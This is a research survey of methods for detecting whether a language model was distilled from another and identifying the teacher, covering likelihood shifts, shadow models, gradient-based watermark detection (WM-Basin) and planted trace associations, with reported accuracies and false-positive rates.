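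Jang and colleagues tested this on seven public students of R1. With the original ten candidates, SCOUT chose R1 for all seven. When they added the other six students to the pool for each test, SCOUT chose R1 for only one. Every other method that used only current text also dropped to one student. Reference-based detection, which used a checkpoint from before distillation, still chose R1 for six.

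Popular teachers have many public students, and a developer might well train on text from one of those. An investigator who leaves these students out of the comparison may identify the wrong member of the family, but including them may produce no clear answer. In such cases tag patterns can at best support a claim about a family of related models, and the investigator needs an earlier checkpoint or other records to narrow it down.

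Calibration also can't remove a resemblance between a particular suspect and candidate when it comes from something other than distillation, such as a shared base model. Jang and colleagues prove that no correction that depends only on the candidate can do this in general. They advise against treating attribution as conclusive evidence of a model's training history. Later training on another teacher's answers can also make the earlier teacher impossible to identify.

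### Learning the patterns instead of choosing them

Replacing words with tags discards most of what a text contains. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, keep the words and train a language model to learn which habits distinguish one model family from another. Their method, ATLAS, starts with an ordinary language model and trains a small set of extra weights for each candidate family, so that one version predicts GPT's writing well, another Claude's and another Gemini's. The investigator then checks which version assigns the highest probability to the suspect model's text. These probabilities come from the investigator's own models, so the method needs only text from the suspect.

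To identify teachers, ATLAS also corrects for candidates that seem close to everything. It subtracts the original model's score, then compares the result with scores for text by Mistral and Llama models, which belong to none of the three families.

Ko and colleagues tested six public student models whose developers had named a GPT, Claude or Gemini model as the teacher. ATLAS matched all six to the right family, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to it. The two GPT students had different base models, one from Qwen and one from Llama, so their match did not simply come from a shared base. The test was small, and it identified only the teacher's family.

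They also applied the method to deployed models with no disclosed teacher, without assuming they had been distilled. Claude was the closest family for 93.8% of texts from MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, 85.2% from Kimi-K2.6 and 84.7% from GLM 5.2, while GPT was closest for 90.6% of texts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi-K2.6 seldom gave a wrong identity in Krishna and Jain's tests, so a model can resemble another in style even if it rarely claims to be that model.

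Five more models, including xAI's Grok-4.7, were all closest to GPT. Because one of the three families must always rank closest, ATLAS also reports the share of texts that the original model explains at least as well as any of the three versions. That share was at most 0.4% for the seven deployed models in the main comparison, but 68.2% for Falcon3-7B and 74.6% for Granite-3.0-8B, which have no reported distillation from these families. The deployed models' resemblance to GPT or Claude is therefore not just a result of having only three options. But Falcon3 and Granite-3.0 are also smaller and older, and newer models may have picked up the same habits from chatbot text on the web.

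## Measuring what training changed in the suspect model

Two models can resemble each other because they were trained on the same web text. To account for this, an investigator would ideally compare the suspect with the model its developer would have produced without using the teacher. Any resemblance that model has to the teacher must have another cause, so only the suspect's additional resemblance is evidence of distillation.

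Researchers can make this comparison when they control the training. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) compares versions of the same student classifiers trained with and without a teacher. The classifiers recognise jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. In all 30 pairings of teacher and student, the version trained with a teacher repeated more of that teacher's mistakes than the version trained without one. When two teachers disagreed about a jet they should have rejected, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher did.

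An investigator can't rerun another company's training with the teacher left out, so they must approximate the model this would have produced. The two main substitutes are an earlier checkpoint of the suspect and a set of shadow models.

### Subtracting an earlier checkpoint

Rawat and colleagues use an earlier checkpoint, which they call the reference. The investigator sends public prompts to each candidate teacher and collects the answers. For each answer y, the investigator then computes the average negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token under both the reference R and the suspect S. The candidate's score is the average of

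NLL_R(y) − NLL_S(y)

over all prompts. A positive score means that whatever training took place between the reference and the suspect made this candidate's text more probable.

Suppose there are two candidates, A and B.

| Candidate | NLL under the reference | NLL under the suspect | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Training made a typical token in A's text about 35% more probable, compared with 5% for B's, so the change points to A. An investigator who looked only at the suspect would choose B, because the suspect predicts B's text better than A's. But the reference already predicted B's text well, perhaps because B writes short, conventional answers.

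A positive shift is weak evidence by itself, because training on any mathematics solutions would probably make every candidate's mathematics answers more likely. If such training lowered the suspect's NLL by a further 0.10 on both candidates' answers, the shifts would be 0.40 and 0.15, and A would still lead by 0.25. Comparing candidates removes effects that apply to all equally, but not an effect that favours one candidate's kind of text, such as training on long reasoning traces when only A writes them.

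The investigator needs only text from the candidates, but needs token probabilities from the suspect and the reference. These must be probabilities for text that another model wrote, so a service that reports them only for its own answers isn't enough. Anyone can compute them for a model with published weights, but for a closed model the investigator depends on what the provider offers.

### Tests on students with known teachers

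Rawat and colleagues' controlled trials used the same three teachers and four candidates as the later SCOUT tests. The researchers trained 24 students from four small models, using two sets of mathematics and reasoning prompts, and kept the 19 that improved on their base models. They cut every teacher's answers to 2,048 tokens so that length wouldn't reveal the teacher, and tested each student on the prompt set it had not trained on.

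The table shows the share of each teacher's students that each method traced to the right teacher. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Method | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen-3-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding cosine | 100% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Suspect's likelihood for the candidate's text | 28.6% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, adjusted for how well the text compresses | 100% | 0% | 0% |
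| Candidate's likelihood for the suspect's text | 100% | 33.3% | 0% |
| Likelihood shift | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Every method except the likelihood shift named the wrong teacher for every student of GPT-OSS. A noisy method would have got some of them right, so these methods must systematically favour other candidates' text. The reference alone doesn't explain the likelihood shift's success. When Rawat and colleagues used a reference with embedding cosine, accuracy rose from 16.7% to 66.7% for Qwen's students but stayed at zero for GPT-OSS's.

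The fourth row reverses the direction, which would be useful when the teacher's owner has the teacher's probabilities but the suspect returns only text. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a more careful version for models that handle both images and text. This version corrects the teacher's confidence for how easy each example is for most models, then tests whether the corrected differences tend to be positive. A small p-value rules out random variation between examples, but not the possibility that both models learned the same habits elsewhere.

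The likelihood shift also identified all 19 teachers with programming prompts, even though the students had learned from mathematics and reasoning problems.

Very little training is enough to change the ranking. Rawat and colleagues saved checkpoints of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student after every 16 training examples. After the first 16, the scores were exactly zero, because the learning rate starts near zero and the first update left the weights unchanged. After 32, the real teacher ranked first in all three runs, each with a different teacher, and stayed first until the end of training. These students had seen only the teacher's text since the reference checkpoint, so the experiment does not show that 32 examples would leave a measurable trace among the millions of others in a commercial training run.

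Rawat and colleagues then tested seven public students of DeepSeek-R1, whose exact prompts and training settings they did not know. DeepSeek trained six of them, and another group trained the seventh, s1.1-32B, on data that R1 generated. The ten candidate teachers included Claude Opus 4.6, o1, o3 and GPT-OSS-120B. R1 ranked first for all seven students on both prompt sets.

All seven students have R1 as their teacher, so the result is better evidence about R1 than about teachers in general. On one of the prompt sets, word overlap also identified R1 for every student once the researchers subtracted the reference, so R1 may be unusually easy to recognise.

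In the controlled tests, the largest p-value for these rankings was about 10⁻⁷¹, so the rankings weren't an accident of which prompts the researchers chose. But a small p-value here doesn't establish distillation. The null hypothesis was that each candidate is equally likely to come first on any prompt, and a model distilled from none of the candidates would also violate it if later training suited some candidates' text better than others', as it usually will.

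### Choosing the reference

The ideal reference is the checkpoint where distillation started. An investigator may have only a related model, so Rawat and colleagues tried four references on students built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Reference | Llama-3.3-70B's students identified | GPT-OSS-120B's students identified |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the starting point | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an older and larger relative | 100% | 100% |
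| Llama-3.2-3B, without instruction training | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without instruction training | 100% | 0% |

The reference's size and age mattered less than whether it had gone through instruction training. With a base model as the reference, the shift also includes everything that instruction training changed. That training probably favours tidy, complete answers like Llama's over the clipped notes in GPT-OSS's reasoning, but the experiment did not test this.

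The failures were large. With the smaller base model as the reference, Rawat and colleagues sorted each candidate's scores and compared them rank by rank, and GPT-OSS came first in only 1.5% of the comparisons. An investigator using that reference would have had no reason to suspect GPT-OSS.

A reference model can also be too recent, as Jang and colleagues found when they used one that had already learned from R1. The investigator therefore needs to know something about the suspect's history before measuring the suspect, and its developer may be the only one who knows that history.

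### From naming a teacher to detecting distillation

Some candidate always ranks first, so Rawat and colleagues use the lead, which is the best candidate's average score minus the runner-up's, to decide whether distillation took place. The lead should be large if the teacher is in the pool, while the candidates should score more alike if it is missing.

The test checks whether the top candidate teacher's lead over its rivals is significantly above a threshold set using students with known teachers. The threshold isn't zero because, with about 200 prompts, even a negligible lead can be statistically significant, including for models that were not distilled. The p-value is multiplied by the number of rival candidates because the top candidate wasn't chosen in advance. The same candidate must also lead on both prompt sets.

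In the example with A and B, A's lead is 0.25, well above the threshold of 0.067 that worked best for the controlled students. If a third candidate had a shift of 0.27, A would still be the best match, but its lead would fall to 0.03, which is below the threshold, so the method would report no distillation.

Like Jang and colleagues, Rawat and colleagues measured false detections by removing the real teacher from the pool. They set the threshold once using other students of the same teachers, and once without any students of the suspect's teacher.

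| Real teacher | Students detected | False detections, teacher used in calibration | False detections, teacher new to calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| All | 13 of 19 | 0 of 19 | 5 of 19 |

The size of the shift depends much more on the teacher than on the student. GPT-OSS and Qwen write reasoning traces, and their students show large shifts. Llama does not write them, and six of its seven students had leads too small to detect. If the calibration data include Llama's students but not GPT-OSS's, the threshold is too low for students of GPT-OSS. When GPT-OSS is not in the candidate pool, the remaining candidates' scores for those students can still differ by more than the threshold. Rawat and colleagues call this explanation suggestive because it rests on only three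 teachers. Jang and colleagues' rerun produced more false detections with both kinds of calibration.

The threshold of 0.067 also failed to transfer to real models. It gave the right answer in 85.5% of cases on the controlled students, but in 53.6% on the seven students of R1. Always giving the same answer would have scored 50% on the R1 students, because R1 was in the pool for half of those cases.

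Refitting the threshold for each R1 student using the other six raised accuracy to 92.9%. The method then detected six of the seven students and made no false detections when R1 was missing. It missed s1.1-32B, whose lead on one prompt set was 0.105, below the threshold of 0.176.

To make a credible accusation, an investigator therefore needs calibration students distilled from the same teacher. The teacher's owner can train some, but an outside investigator would first have to collect many of the teacher's answers. As with SCOUT, every suspect in these tests was a student of some teacher, so the tests don't give a false-positive rate for models that weren't distilled.

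### Unusual characters in o1's text

Rawat and colleagues found a more specific trace for OpenAI's o1 and o3, which often use characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 characters that covers unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation. They made a copy of each o1 answer that replaces every non-ASCII character with a code, so that ≤ becomes \u2264. They subtracted the likelihood shift for the coded copy from the shift for the original. The difference should be positive for a model that learned o1's habits, because training made the original characters more probable.

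Rawat and colleagues trained four students on o1's summarised reasoning and answers to 1,000 questions. On 100 new questions, the students' gaps ranged from 0.057 to 0.073. The largest gap among the nine controls, which were Llama and Gemma models that the researchers did not expect to have learned from o1, was 0.037. Three controls had gaps significantly above zero, so a test based on statistical significance alone would have wrongly flagged them. The size of the gap separated the two groups, but with only four students and nine controls, the boundary is uncertain. The researchers treat the signal as a cue and not as evidence that can stand alone.

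### What the method suggests about three disputed models

Rawat and colleagues also applied both methods to models whose developers have not fully disclosed how they trained them.

| Suspect | Reference | Highest-ranked candidates | o1 character gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | QwQ-32B-Preview | DeepSeek-R1 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-MoE-16B | o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-2 XL | DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview | 0.83 |

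The evidence of distillation is strongest for QwQ-32B. Its reference is an earlier version of the same model, R1 led clearly on both prompt sets, and the dates fit. Alibaba released the preview in November 2024, DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and QwQ-32B followed in March 2025, so R1's answers could have entered the training data between the two versions. The scores don't show whether Alibaba collected those answers itself or used a dataset that someone else had made from them.

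The result for DeepSeek-R1 is much weaker. Its reference is an older and much smaller base model, so the shift reflects far more than one round of distillation. In the controlled test, references without instruction training also failed completely for GPT-OSS's students. The two leading candidates may be related, since Rawat and colleagues suspect QwQ-32B-Preview also learned from o1.

R1's character gap is more than ten times as large as the gaps of the students that certainly learned from o1. This might reflect much more training on o1's text, but the distant reference could also account for part of it. The controls were all compared with close relatives, so they do not show how large the gap can become when an innocent model is compared with a much older one. GPT-OSS-120B's gap depended heavily on the reference. It was 0.83 with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019, and 0.32 with the smaller GPT-OSS-20B.

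GPT-OSS had no suitable earlier checkpoint, and Rawat and colleagues included it mainly to show what happens without one. They call the conclusion highly uncertain. OpenAI made both o1 and GPT-OSS, so even a confirmed link between them would not be evidence of unauthorised copying.

Rawat and colleagues describe all three cases as "preliminary exploration rather than evidence sufficient to support definitive conclusions". They validated the method on students that learned from one teacher in their last stage of training, but a commercial model may learn from several teachers at different stages. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the study. Because the cases involve models from OpenAI and its competitors, an independent rerun would be especially useful.

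### Training models with each possible history

Chen and Du's shadow models can replace the missing checkpoint. The investigator checks whether the suspect is more similar to the shadows distilled from the teacher or to the independent ones. In Chen and Du's experiment, the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and every suspect and shadow started from Llama-3.2-3B. They trained 50 shadows in each group on random halves of 500 questions. Each distilled shadow differs from its independent counterpart only in the answers it learned to write, so the effects of the base model, questions and training settings should cancel out.

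They give every model the teacher's reasoning for each question and measure one of three things:

- the average log-probability of the teacher's tokens;
- the model's average uncertainty about the next token;
- the share of positions at which the model's first choice matches the teacher's token.

The first two need token probabilities, but the third needs only the tokens the model writes, provided the investigator can supply the start of an answer for the model to continue.

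For each question, the distilled shadows' values have one average and spread, and the independent shadows' values have another. Chen and Du model both groups as bell curves and compute the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the first curve explains the suspect's value than the second. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.90 for distilled shadows and −1.10 for independent ones, with a standard deviation of 0.20 in both groups. If the suspect scores −0.95, the ratio is

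[(−0.95 + 1.10)² − (−0.95 + 0.90)²] / (2 × 0.20²) = 0.25.

This value is about 1.3 times as likely under the distilled history as under the independent one, which is very weak evidence. If all 500 questions gave the same result, the total would be 125. That would be overwhelming evidence if the questions were independent, but one quirk of the model can affect many answers. To avoid assuming independence, Chen and Du compute the p-value by comparing the suspect's total with those of the independent shadows.

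The signals separated the two groups much better when questions were combined. With a single question, the three signals had AUCs between 0.64 and 0.67 and caught less than 10% of distilled cases at a 5% false-positive rate. With all the questions, each signal separated the groups perfectly, and the p-value reached its minimum of 1/51. Students from the teacher's own model family were even easier to separate, which Chen and Du take as evidence that formatting differences between Qwen and Llama did not produce the result.

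The study is small, with one teacher and one base model in the main experiment. None of its independent shadows were trained on another model's reasoning traces, so a suspect trained on a different teacher's traces might look more like the distilled group than the independent one. The experiment did not test this possibility. To rule it out, an investigator would need a third group of shadows trained on other teachers' traces.

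Cost is another obstacle. Chen and Du fine-tuned 100 shadow models with three billion parameters each, and doing the same with models near the size of today's leading ones could be very expensive. Jang and colleagues mention a method, Distillation Lineage Inspector, that can work with text alone but still requires the investigator to distill shadow models.

### Detection from published weights

Shi and colleagues create test images with a generator that depends on the student's published weights. Many image networks store the average and spread of their internal activity during training, and the generator learns to make images that reproduce those statistics.

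With 100 generated images, the two scores identified the right teacher among four candidates for 87% and 89% of students on CIFAR-10, and among three candidates for 75% and 79% on ImageNet. For text-to-image models, the comparison used pictures generated from an empty prompt. With 50 pictures, it identified the teachers of all ten public students, again from three candidates. One suggested explanation for why the empty prompt works well is that distillation of these models often uses empty prompts too.

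They also measured how much a student has to learn from its teacher before the method works. Their students minimised

(1 − λ) × error on the true labels + λ × distance from the teacher's outputs.

When λ was below 0.5, a student could be as far from its teacher as from an independently trained model of the same design as the student, and the method could fail. This is reason to doubt that any similarity test will detect a teacher that supplied a small part of a suspect's training. The 0.5 limit applies only to these image classifiers, and Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work.

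### Tracing individual sentences

An investigator who has the student's starting checkpoint and the teacher's probabilities can look for the teacher's influence within a single answer. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) takes text that the distilled student wrote and calculates how probable each sentence is under the original student, the teacher and the distilled student. A sentence's probability is the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities, so sentences don't score lower just for being long.

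| Type of sentence | Original student | Teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: all three find it about equally probable | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Teacher: much more probable under the teacher | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Student: much more probable under the original student | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Boosted: similar before, but distillation raised it | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

In three public student models, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the text on average. Teacher sentences were especially common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans its approach.

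To test whether this could identify a teacher, Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis on a student they had trained on R1's answers, with GPT-OSS-120B in place of R1 as the teacher. The share of teacher sentences fell and the share of student sentences rose. They conclude that the method can identify the real teacher "to some extent", which is fair given that they made one comparison between two candidates.

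The labels also depend on how well the original student can handle the text. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student started from a model that works well only up to about 4,000 tokens. Beyond that length, the labels on its sentences quickly shifted to "teacher". The original student probably assigns low probabilities to almost anything that far into an answer, so the same sentences might have been labeled "teacher" if the comparison had used a different teacher that can handle long text. The investigator would need to run several candidate teachers on the same passages before treating those sentences as evidence against one of them.

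### Finding the questions used for distillation

Zhang and colleagues use a score called Token Probability Deviation (TPD) to find the questions a student model was trained on. TPD needs no reference checkpoint because it compares the suspect's behaviour on different questions. Older methods that measure the probability of the question itself did little better than guessing.

In the main tests, the reference value was 1, and TPD raised each token's shortfall to the power 0.6 before averaging over the tokens that had one:

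TPD = average of (1 − p)^0.6.

If three tokens have probabilities of 1, 0.98 and 0.70, the score is about 0.29. If they have probabilities of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, it is about 0.47. The lower score suggests that the student trained on the question.

How well this works depends heavily on the training data. For the largest Qwen model tested, with 32 billion parameters, the AUC was 0.918 on the S1 dataset, 0.728 on LIMO and 0.649 on S1.1. The lowest AUC, 0.562 for a 14-billion-parameter model on S1.1, was close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

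TPD might help with one weakness of Chen and Du's test, which assumes that the suspect trained on the questions the investigator uses. A teacher's owner could compare TPD scores for logged questions with scores for similar questions that nobody sent to the teacher. An AUC of 0.562 is too low to determine whether the student saw any particular question, but the average difference over hundreds of questions could still be informative.

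## Marks planted in the teacher's outputs

The comparisons so far all look for habits the teacher already had, which a model that wasn't distilled from it could share for another reason. Xu, Robey and colleagues write in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) that companies that suspect distillation still lack statistically grounded methods to prove it.

On one view, only a secret mark planted before any copying can distinguish copying from coincidence. The teacher's owner draws a random key and uses it to influence the teacher's word choices. Shared web text or a shared base model can make two models write alike, but neither can make a model favour the words selected by a secret key. Chang and colleagues therefore argue that if a suspect model's text depends on the key, the dependence can only have come from training on marked text. Because the owner knows how they drew the key, they can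 also calculate how often a match would occur by chance, without finding similar models that weren't trained on the teacher's text.

### How a keyed watermark works

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and". "Grey" and "overcast" both fit, and a language model normally uses a random number to pick between them. A watermarked model instead computes that number from the key and the preceding few words. The choice still looks random to a reader, but anyone with the key can repeat the calculation and check whether the text matches it.

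The green-list watermark is the simplest version to work through. At each position, the key and the preceding tokens determine which part of the vocabulary is "green", and the model raises the scores of the green tokens. If a quarter of the vocabulary is green at each position, 200 tokens of unmarked text would contain about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6. A count of 80 would be almost five standard deviations above that average.

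A green-list watermark makes some words more common. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text watermarks change only the source of the randomness, so each word keeps its usual probability when averaged over many keys.

### How a student inherits the mark

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that a student can learn a teacher's watermark along with its answers. The paper calls this radioactivity, a term from earlier research on marked images. If the watermark's key led the teacher to write "grey" after "cold and", training on that text makes the student slightly more likely to write "grey" there too.

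The trace is faint because the key selects a new green list for each context. A student learns nothing about the lists for contexts that its training text didn't contain, so an ordinary watermark detector usually finds too little in the student's writing. Sander and colleagues looked only where a trace was likely. When they had the suspect's token scores, they fed marked teacher text into the suspect and checked at each position whether its predicted next token was green. When they had just the suspect's text, they counted only tokens whose preceding words often appeared in the teacher's marked text.

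They also counted each combination of context and token only once. Otherwise, if a phrase the suspect model used often happened to be green, every repetition would look like new evidence. They skipped contexts that had already appeared in a marked prompt, because the suspect could copy the pattern from the prompt.

In the main experiment, a Llama 2 chat model generated about 14 million tokens of instructions and answers. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama student on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. With access to the student's token scores, they detected the mark with a p-value below 10⁻⁵ when only 5% of the training text carried it. The owner didn't need to know exactly which outputs the student had trained on, although knowing helped. The p-value was around 10⁻⁶ when 0.1% of the outputs the owner had stored were in the training data, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% were.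 The student's average score on four benchmarks was 15.8% without any marked text and 15.7% when all the text was marked, so a developer would be unlikely to notice the mark from these scores.

### Watermark Basins

Most commercial models return only text, and the text-only version of this test is much weaker. Chang and colleagues at Meta, including Sander and Fernandez, looked for a trace that doesn't require exact contexts to recur.

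Researchers trained two copies of the same base model, one on watermarked text and one on unmarked text from the same teacher. Subtracting the weight changes that both copies shared left a direction specific to the watermark key. Moving the watermarked student's weights a small distance along this direction destroyed the watermark signal, while much larger moves along the ordinary training direction left it detectable. The researchers call the region where the signal persists a watermark basin.

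Their detector, WM-Basin, looks for the same direction using only the suspect's text.

1. **Collect text.** The owner sends the suspect 1,900 prompts on one subject. On 512 other prompts, the teacher answers once with the real key and once with each of 999 decoy keys, which the owner draws in the same way but never uses for customers.
2. **Turn the text into gradients.** Here a gradient is a list of the small weight changes that would make a model more likely to produce a text. The owner calculates it with a fixed probe model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that never trained on marked text. Averaging over answers and compressing the result gives 8,192 numbers for the suspect and 8,192 for each key.
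3. **Remove what clean models have in common.** All mathematical answers push the probe in similar directions. The owner puts text from 43 public models through the same steps, finds the 100 directions that account for most of the variation between them, and removes those directions from every gradient.
4. **Compare the remainders.** The score for each key is the cosine between what is left of its gradient and what is left of the suspect's.
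5. **Rank the real key.** The owner counts the decoys that score at least as high as the real key and turns the count into a p-value with the formula that Chen and Du use, with decoys in place of innocent shadow models.

Suppose each gradient had only three numbers, and the first came from the subject matter. The suspect's gradient is (10, 1, 0.5), the real key's is (10, 1, 0) and a decoy's is (10, 0, −1). The suspect's cosines with the real key and the decoy are 1.00 and 0.98, so both look almost equally close. Without the first number, the cosines are 0.89 and −0.45, and only the real key matches.

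If the real key ranks first among 1,000 keys, p = 1/1,000, or 0.001, which is the lowest value that 999 decoys allow.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect's outputs on the audited subject contain no information about the key. If it is true, the real key is another random draw, equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. This holds whatever the suspect's base model or writing style, because those affect the real key and the decoys alike. Rejecting the hypothesis means the suspect was trained on marked text. The developer might have queried the teacher for that text or found it in a dataset that someone else published.

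Only someone who can run the teacher with chosen keys can perform this test, in practice the owner or an auditor working with the owner. Building the set of 1,000 keys took around 450 hours on a GPU, but the owner can reuse it. Testing each new suspect model then takes about 1.6 hours.

### How often it detects a student

Chang and colleagues distilled the mathematical reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model into 24 different models, making 50 students from each. They repeated this for watermarks whose key combines with one, two or three preceding tokens, so each row of the table covers 1,200 students. Longer contexts make detection harder because a given sequence of three tokens recurs less often than a given single token. The table compares WM-Basin with the text-only test from Sander and colleagues at three false-positive rates.

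| Context used by the watermark | WM-Basin, 5% | WM-Basin, 1% | WM-Basin, 0.1% | Token test, 5% | Token test, 1% | Token test, 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 92% | 86% | 79% | 71% | 52% | 29% |
| Two tokens | 86% | 78% | 66% | 52% | 29% | 12% |
| Three tokens | 80% | 65% | 45% | 20% | 7% | 1.3% |

WM-Basin is clearly better in every setting, but at the strictest threshold it still misses more than half of the students in the hardest setting. Chang and colleagues say it mostly misses students that failed to learn the task, so a developer could avoid detection only by giving up the ability they wanted to copy. That fits the results for the smallest models, but not for students built from Qwen3-8B-Base. These students solved 87% of a set of school mathematics problems, yet the test caught only 24% of them in the hardest setting.

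Detection also depends on the choice of watermark. With three-token contexts and a 0.1% false-positive rate, WM-Basin detected every student when the teacher used Gumbel-max, 78% when it used SynthID-Text and 34% when it used green lists. The teacher's sampling temperature matters too, because a lower temperature leaves fewer choices for the key to influence. Lowering it from 1.0 to 0.5 reduced detection from 88% to 22% for one student model in that setting.

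#### When little of the training text carries the mark

In these tests, every training example carried the mark. When Chang and colleagues mixed in unmarked examples from the same teacher, WM-Basin did no better than chance if 10% or less of the reasoning traces were marked. Its detection rate rose above 90%, at a 1% false-positive rate, once three quarters of the traces were marked. A developer who combines one teacher's answers with a large amount of other data could therefore escape this test without trying to.

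Sander and colleagues detected the marks at 5%, but they had the student's token scores and about 700,000 marked tokens. In the newer experiment, 10% amounted to 190 marked traces, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from the low percentage and how much from the small number of marked examples.

The training method also affects detection. The students learned through LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, with a higher rank meaning more of them. The detector caught every student in this comparison at rank 512, the setting used in the main tests, but only 16% of them at rank 16.

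#### When the test covers the wrong subject

The owner has to guess which subject the developer copied. Chang and colleagues tested 100 students distilled on one mathematics collection, OpenR1-Math. The tests used the one-token watermark, a 1% false-positive rate, and prompts from OpenR1-Math and four other sources.

| Subject of the test prompts | Students detected by WM-Basin |
|---|---|
| OpenR1-Math | 100% |
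| MATH, another mathematics collection | 74% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 14% |
| Programming | 5% |
| Conversation | 1% |

Detection on conversation was no better than chance. Even school mathematics was too different from the training problems for reliable detection, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation, even when the owner tests the right general subject.

#### False positives for a particular key

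The ranking guarantees the false-positive rate only on average over all the keys the owner might have drawn, but an accusation depends on one key. Chang and colleagues tested each of their 1,000 keys on text from clean models, using a threshold meant to flag 5%. The median key flagged 4.3%, but the worst flagged between 23% and 26%, depending on the context length. Part of this spread is due to chance, because each key had only 129 tests, and the worst of 1,000 perfectly calibrated keys could still reach about 13.5%. Even so, an accused developer could reasonably ask for the error rate of the key used against them.

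Ordinary watermark tests also rely on assumptions about keys. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (2026) says that the green-list test's guarantee is marginal and assumes the lists for different contexts are independent.

### Choosing words a student is likely to learn

A green list raises the score of every green word equally, including words that a student would almost never use. Xu and colleagues instead concentrate the mark on words that a student is likely to learn. Because they don't know which model the developer will train, they use a proxy model in its place. At each position, they change a word's score in proportion to

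q × (G − L),

where q is the proxy's probability for the word, G is 1 if the word is green and 0 otherwise, and L is the total probability the proxy gives to green words.

Suppose the proxy expects "grey" with probability 0.5, "overcast" with 0.3, "windy" with 0.19 and "purple" with 0.01, and that "grey" and "purple" are green. L is 0.51, so the change is about +0.245 for "grey", +0.005 for "purple" and −0.153 for "overcast". An ordinary green list would promote "purple" as much as "grey", which would make the text worse and teach the student very little.

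To test a suspect, the owner gives it n different contexts and measures the share g of next words that are green. If the expected share is γ, then

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²).

With 10,000 contexts and an expected share of 25%, an observed share of 26% gives p ≈ 0.14, while 26.5% gives p ≈ 0.01. The null hypothesis is that the student's text is independent of the key. WM-Basin's null hypothesis is similar but limited to one subject.

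On school mathematics problems, Xu and colleagues compared their method with ordinary green lists at strengths that left the teacher equally accurate. The p-value was 0.01 with their method and 0.09 with green lists. Their method also gave a better balance between detection and quality on conversation and programming. A p-value of 0.01 is ten times the strictest threshold Chang and colleagues used, although the formula is conservative and more contexts could lower the p-value. The method also biases the teacher's choice of words, so a stronger mark somewhat lowers the quality of every answer.

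### Hiding an association in reasoning traces

In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) plant a secret association of the form "trigger = target" instead of a statistical pattern. A second model rewrites some of the teacher's reasoning to include the association before the customer receives it. The owner later queries the suspect model to see whether it has learned the association.

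They put the association in 10% of the traces from a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and trained three kinds of student. For each number of queries, they ran 100 trials with different prompts.

| Student | Detected with 5 queries | Detected with 20 queries | False alarms with 5 queries | False alarms with 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55% | 99% | 0% | 0% |
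| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The teacher's accuracy was 91.0% with the rewritten traces and 88.8% with the originals. Green lists lowered accuracy to 71.2% and never identified either Llama student, even with 20 queries.

An association is easier to find than a statistical pattern because the owner knows what to ask about. This helps explain why 20 queries were enough with 10% of traces marked, while WM-Basin failed at that level with 1,900 prompts. But the false-alarm rates come from repeated trials on undistilled versions of the same three models, so they are weak evidence of how often the test would wrongly flag other undistilled models. Decoys could help here too if the owner drew many random associations, planted only one, and checked whether the suspect model shows it more strongly than the rest.

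A planted mark can still lead to false positives if undistilled models also produce it. Ma and colleagues tested an older method that replaces words in the teacher's answers with chosen synonyms. With five queries, it falsely flagged undistilled models in 76% to 80% of trials, presumably because those models often use the same synonyms.

### Which companies now mark text

Companies have started to watermark text mainly because the EU AI Act requires providers to make AI-generated content identifiable by machine. About 190 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed the accompanying voluntary code of practice by August 2026, according to *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026). Companies that have signed may not yet watermark their text.

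| Company | Watermark | Consumer products | API, which lets programs query the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text | Supported models, worldwide | Supported models, worldwide |
| Google | SynthID-Text | Gemini app and website | Not mentioned in Google's statement about the app and website |
| OpenAI | textGrain | Eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU | Only if the customer opts in |

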